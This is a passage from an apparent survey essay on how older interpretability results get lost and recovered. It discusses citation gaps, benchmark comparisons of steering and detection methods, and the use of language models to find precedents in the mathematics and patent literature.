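| Levey's bounds | The calculation returned through interval arithmetic | Levey published in a patent, and the mathematics was common knowledge |
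| Relevance estimate in *Skeletonization* | People remember the paper for pruning | The purpose and vocabulary changed |
| TREPAN | Rule-extraction researchers kept citing it, but Frosst and Hinton didn't | Different groups read different papers |
| Extraction of automata | Later researchers built on it openly | Some of the same people stayed |
| Language probes from 2016 to 2020 | Newcomers repeated them within a few years | The groups used separate venues, and guides began in 2021 or 2022 |

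These explanations are judgements about what is most likely, and several causes may have contributed. Patents are the clearest case, because few people who study neural networks would think to search them. The explanation for *Skeletonization* is weaker. Pruning remained an active subject, so people who worked on attribution patching could have come across the paper there and seen no connection, or they could have missed it.

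Reference lists can't settle such questions, because a missing citation looks the same whatever the reason for it. Large citation studies don't help, since they measure the age of references and not whether a better one was missing. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which old papers are good and relevant enough to cite takes expert judgement. Nguyen and Eger also checked some database records by hand and found missing and wrong references, apparently more often in older publications.

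Teaching materials are better evidence of what newcomers were told to read. If a guide starts with work from 2021, its readers would have had to find earlier work for themselves, though some may have done so.

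## Ways of keeping older results in use

A survey that traces methods to their origins spares its readers the search for earlier work. Barez and colleagues do some of this tracing in their survey, which covers Elman's work as well as that of Hinton and Giles. In 1991, Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA) to a recurrent network's hidden units. PCA finds the directions in which data vary most, and Elman used it to follow the network's state as it processed a sentence. The survey also comes with code that reproduces key findings, so readers can try the methods themselves.

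The history takes up about three of the main text's nearly 130 pages. In so little space, authors can say where a method came from but rarely how it failed. Authors can also cite a survey without learning of an earlier warning. Syed and colleagues cited a survey of pruning, the subject people remember *Skeletonization* for, and still had to deal with the vanishing derivative themselves. A survey would help more if it listed each method's known failures next to its origin, which would take only one sentence for the vanishing derivative.

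In October 2025, computer science surveys became harder to share on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv would consider review and position papers in the field only after a journal or conference had accepted them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that authors now have to send proof of acceptance. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, which also quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers fast and easy to write, especially ones without new research results.

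The rule should reduce the number of careless surveys, including any that a model assembles from earlier surveys, repeating their gaps. But it also delays careful ones, and someone who traces a method back to an old patent may struggle to find a conference that will accept the result. Large surveys still reach arXiv. Those by Barez and colleagues and by Lamsiyah and colleagues both appeared there about a year after the change, but surveys that never appeared are much harder to count.

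### Benchmarks with old methods in them

A benchmark that includes old and new methods shows anyone who uses it how they compare, even if that person hasn't read a survey. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma-2 language models. The two tasks were detecting a concept in a text and steering, which means making the model bring the concept into its answers.

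For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. For detection, the score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

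| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, introduced with the benchmark | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
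| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |
| Activation times derivative | not tested | 0.246 |

For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best. For detection, a classifier that counted only the words in the text easily beat sparse autoencoder features chosen by their descriptions. A language model had written the texts, and Wu and colleagues note that word counts can exploit statistical patterns in such writing, so they may do worse on ordinary text. Choosing the features with labelled examples raised the autoencoder's detection score to 0.917, which suggests that poor descriptions caused most of the gap.

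The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This fits the older warning about interpreting a probe's weights, some of which may only cancel noise. If so, steering the model along the probe's direction also changes things unrelated to the concept.

The method in the last row uses the same product as Mozer and Smolensky's relevance estimate. It did worse than guessing at finding concepts in text, but they had designed the estimate for choosing which units to remove. A benchmark can therefore make an old method look useless by testing it on a task it wasn't designed for.

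The same kind of estimate did well in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). One of the benchmark's two parts compares methods for finding circuits. It patches everything outside the circuit and measures how far the model's preference for the right answer moves from the original, where 0 means no change. On a task that required Qwen-2.5 to choose a name, random circuits scored 0.72, exact patching 0.49 and attribution patching 0.15. Attribution patching that averaged derivatives over five steps scored 0.02.

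Surprisingly, the estimates beat the exact calculation. Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the difference. They also point out that exact patching tests each connection separately, but this can't explain the difference because the estimates do the same.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where the model represents a given concept. Researchers patch the chosen part of the activations and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for Gemma-2, averaged over layers.

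| What researchers replace | Answer to a science question | Answer about an object's colour | A city's continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the concept | 88 | 95 | 75 |
| Selected single units | 82 | 84 | 66 |
| Selected PCA directions | 78 | 57 | 63 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 70 | 73 | 64 |
| The whole activation | 63 | 61 | 48 |

Sparse autoencoders did no better than single units, and they did worse than PCA on the science questions. PCA did badly on the colour questions, perhaps because there were only about 100 training examples. Single units were a strong baseline, even though NETtalk's units had discouraged people from interpreting networks one unit at a time. The two findings are compatible because this test selects a group of units, none of which needs to have a clear meaning alone.

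### Results that later work revised

A method may do poorly on a benchmark because of how researchers used it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, repeated the AxBench test with the original feature descriptions and got largely the same result. When they instead labelled features using the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, though they still trailed prompting. The comparison favours the autoencoder because it covers only concepts that the procedure had matched to a feature, and other concepts may have no good feature.

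*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a method that changes activations to imitate the effect of a prompt. The method beat prompting, which had previously led the benchmark, at two of the four layers, but it made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant.

Newer benchmarks cover things that AxBench left out. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench's concepts, which came from sparse autoencoder features, as too narrow and not organised by subject, and instead tests behaviour at several levels of detail. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) extends steering tests to 32 languages, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) checks for a wider range of side effects.

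Some measures do not work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. At some settings, scores on two of its measures fell as the autoencoders were trained for longer, wrongly suggesting that untrained ones were better. Chanin also trained four similar designs from three random starting points each. On many measures, a different design scored best from each starting point, so a researcher who ran the comparison once could easily have published an improvement that was due to chance.

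Benchmarks can bring back an old method only if somebody adds it. Neither AxBench nor MIB tested a second-order correction like the one in *Optimal Brain Damage*, and somebody would have to write the code for one. Even recent methods take work to compare because their code sits in separate repositories with incompatible formats, as *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes. A public competition based on MIB drew three teams for circuits and one for concepts (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

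### Negative results and blog posts

Suppose 20 groups each try an idea that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If journals publish only successes, readers may see one paper in favour of the idea and none of the 19 failures, and the next group then tries the same idea.

A place to publish failures and replications would help, but reviewers would have to spend time on them, and a badly run experiment can fail even if the idea is good. Jørgensen and Hansen's work shows why the details of a failure matter. If people had remembered only that sparse autoencoders were bad at steering, they would have missed the role of the labels.

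Benchmarks already record some failures. One method in the BlackboxNLP competition scored whole paths from input to output, as the causal index did. On the task of choosing a name, where lower results are better, it got 0.02 with GPT-2, among the best results, but 0.57 with Qwen-2.5, not far from the 0.72 for random circuits. A paper about GPT-2 alone could have left out the second result. But people have little reason to enter a method they expect to lose, so a competition can't replace a journal that accepts negative results.

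Work that appears only on blogs and forums may also be lost if the page disappears. AxBench's reference list gives a shortened link as the only address for a 2022 forum post on testing explanations. If the link service closes, the link will stop working even if the post is still online, though the title and authors would still help someone find it. MIB gives the full address for the same post.

Depositing a permanent copy takes little effort, but arXiv requires position papers to be accepted elsewhere first, and Casper's criticism of the field would probably count as one. The rule doesn't cover new research, so Nanda could still submit a paper based on the attribution patching post. A permanent copy is also not evidence of quality. Barez and colleagues cite blog posts, but print citations of work without peer review in a different colour from those of formally published work.

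### Literature search by language models

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that language models can find forgotten results. A public website lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and records which are still open. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open. They attribute such finds to the model's focus on the concepts in a question rather than their wording.

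*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a later study that used Google's Gemini on 700 problems from the list and settled 13. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed new.

Models also solve problems without identifying existing solutions. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, some of which turned out to have known solutions. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), problem 397 had been a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Few people would look there for the answer to an open research problem.

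*From Solvers to Research* counts 24 solutions that AI produced with little human involvement and for which people found comparable literature only afterwards. For another 57, nobody has found any. So at least 24 of these 81 apparently new solutions, or about 30%, had a precedent.

These figures also give a rough idea of how reliable novelty checks are. Suppose 30% of new results have a precedent, and an automated check finds 80% of those precedents. Of every 100 results, the check clears the 70 that are new and 6 that aren't, so about 8% of the cleared results have a precedent. If the check finds only half the precedents, that share rises to about 18%. Passing the check therefore makes a result more likely to be new but doesn't prove that it is.

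Repeating a literature check helps catch older results that the first check missed. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, used AI agents to find candidate problems and check whether they were still open. A second review removed a problem whose answer was already in the literature.

Relevant older results are harder to recognise in interpretability than in mathematics. An Erdős problem has an exact statement, so a reader can check whether an old paper answers it, but deciding whether an extracted automaton is an early kind of circuit takes judgement. *Citing Less Critically* also found that models tend to favour famous work when choosing references for a paper. This bias matters most when someone asks for "relevant papers" and leaves the model to decide what is relevant. Asking for papers that contain a specific calculation leaves less room for it.

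### Searching for a mechanism in patents

Someone looking for the origins of interval bound propagation might search for "certified robustness" or "adversarial examples" and miss the patents from 1989 and 1990, because their titles and subjects don't suggest the method. Levey's patent is about missing details in loan applications, and its title mentions "expert system functionality". The Hitachi patents are about running a plant.

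The calculation has hardly changed, so it would be better to search for a description of its steps, such as working out the lowest and highest total each unit can receive. A language model can compare this description with the full text of a patent, even if the inventor used different terms or wrote only a formula.

Many documents contain similar calculations, so a search can return many false matches. Suppose a database has a million patents, ten of which use the method. If a quick search finds nine of the ten and wrongly selects 0.1% of the rest, it returns about 1,000 false matches. If a slower check of each candidate then wrongly accepts 1% of these, about ten remain, few enough for a person to read along with the real matches in a few days.

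Known pairs of old and new methods would make a good test of this use. Researchers could give a model the formulas from the paper by Gowal and colleagues, without the title or the usual terms, and see whether it finds Levey's patent. They would have to check that the model hadn't already read about the connection. A good score would be much stronger evidence for this use than the results on Erdős problems.

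### When looking back costs too much

Reading takes time, and most old papers won't help with a given project. Suppose 40 papers might be relevant, each takes three hours to read, and one of them would save 80 hours of work. Reading them all takes 120 hours, 40 more than it saves. If a search narrows the list to five that still include the useful one, reading takes 15 hours and saves 65 overall. Better search therefore makes looking back easier to justify.

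Language models also make it easier to rederive old results. In one experiment, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper about gradient descent, the method of moving downhill in small steps. The paper proved a property for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. In about 18 minutes, the model extended the proof to 1.5/L. The paper's second version had already proved the property up to 1.75/L, the largest possible value, so looking up the answer would have given a stronger result. But OpenAI's unreleased models derived the full result without seeing the paper.

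If models can rederive a formula in minutes or hours, researchers have less reason to search for its first appearance. This applies less to warnings, because a researcher who doesn't suspect a problem won't ask a model to look for it.

An old finding may also need new tests before anyone can rely on it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a finding about one model applies to another. Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at about the same time in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions varied between runs and especially between sizes. A researcher could reasonably reuse the timing result, but would have to find the heads again in each model.

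Warnings that follow from arithmetic, such as the one about cancelling paths, don't need this kind of testing. Researchers could store them as small test networks and run every new method on these. For example, if a network outputs min(1, a + b) and both units are on, a method that scores both as unimportant has failed, and the check takes seconds.

Tools for building larger tests already exist. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes Tracr, which turns a short program into a transformer with a known structure. Researchers could therefore include a backup component on purpose. Passing such tests wouldn't show that a method works on an ordinarily trained model, whose structure nobody knows. But people could learn about an old failure by running the tests, without reading the paper that first reported it.
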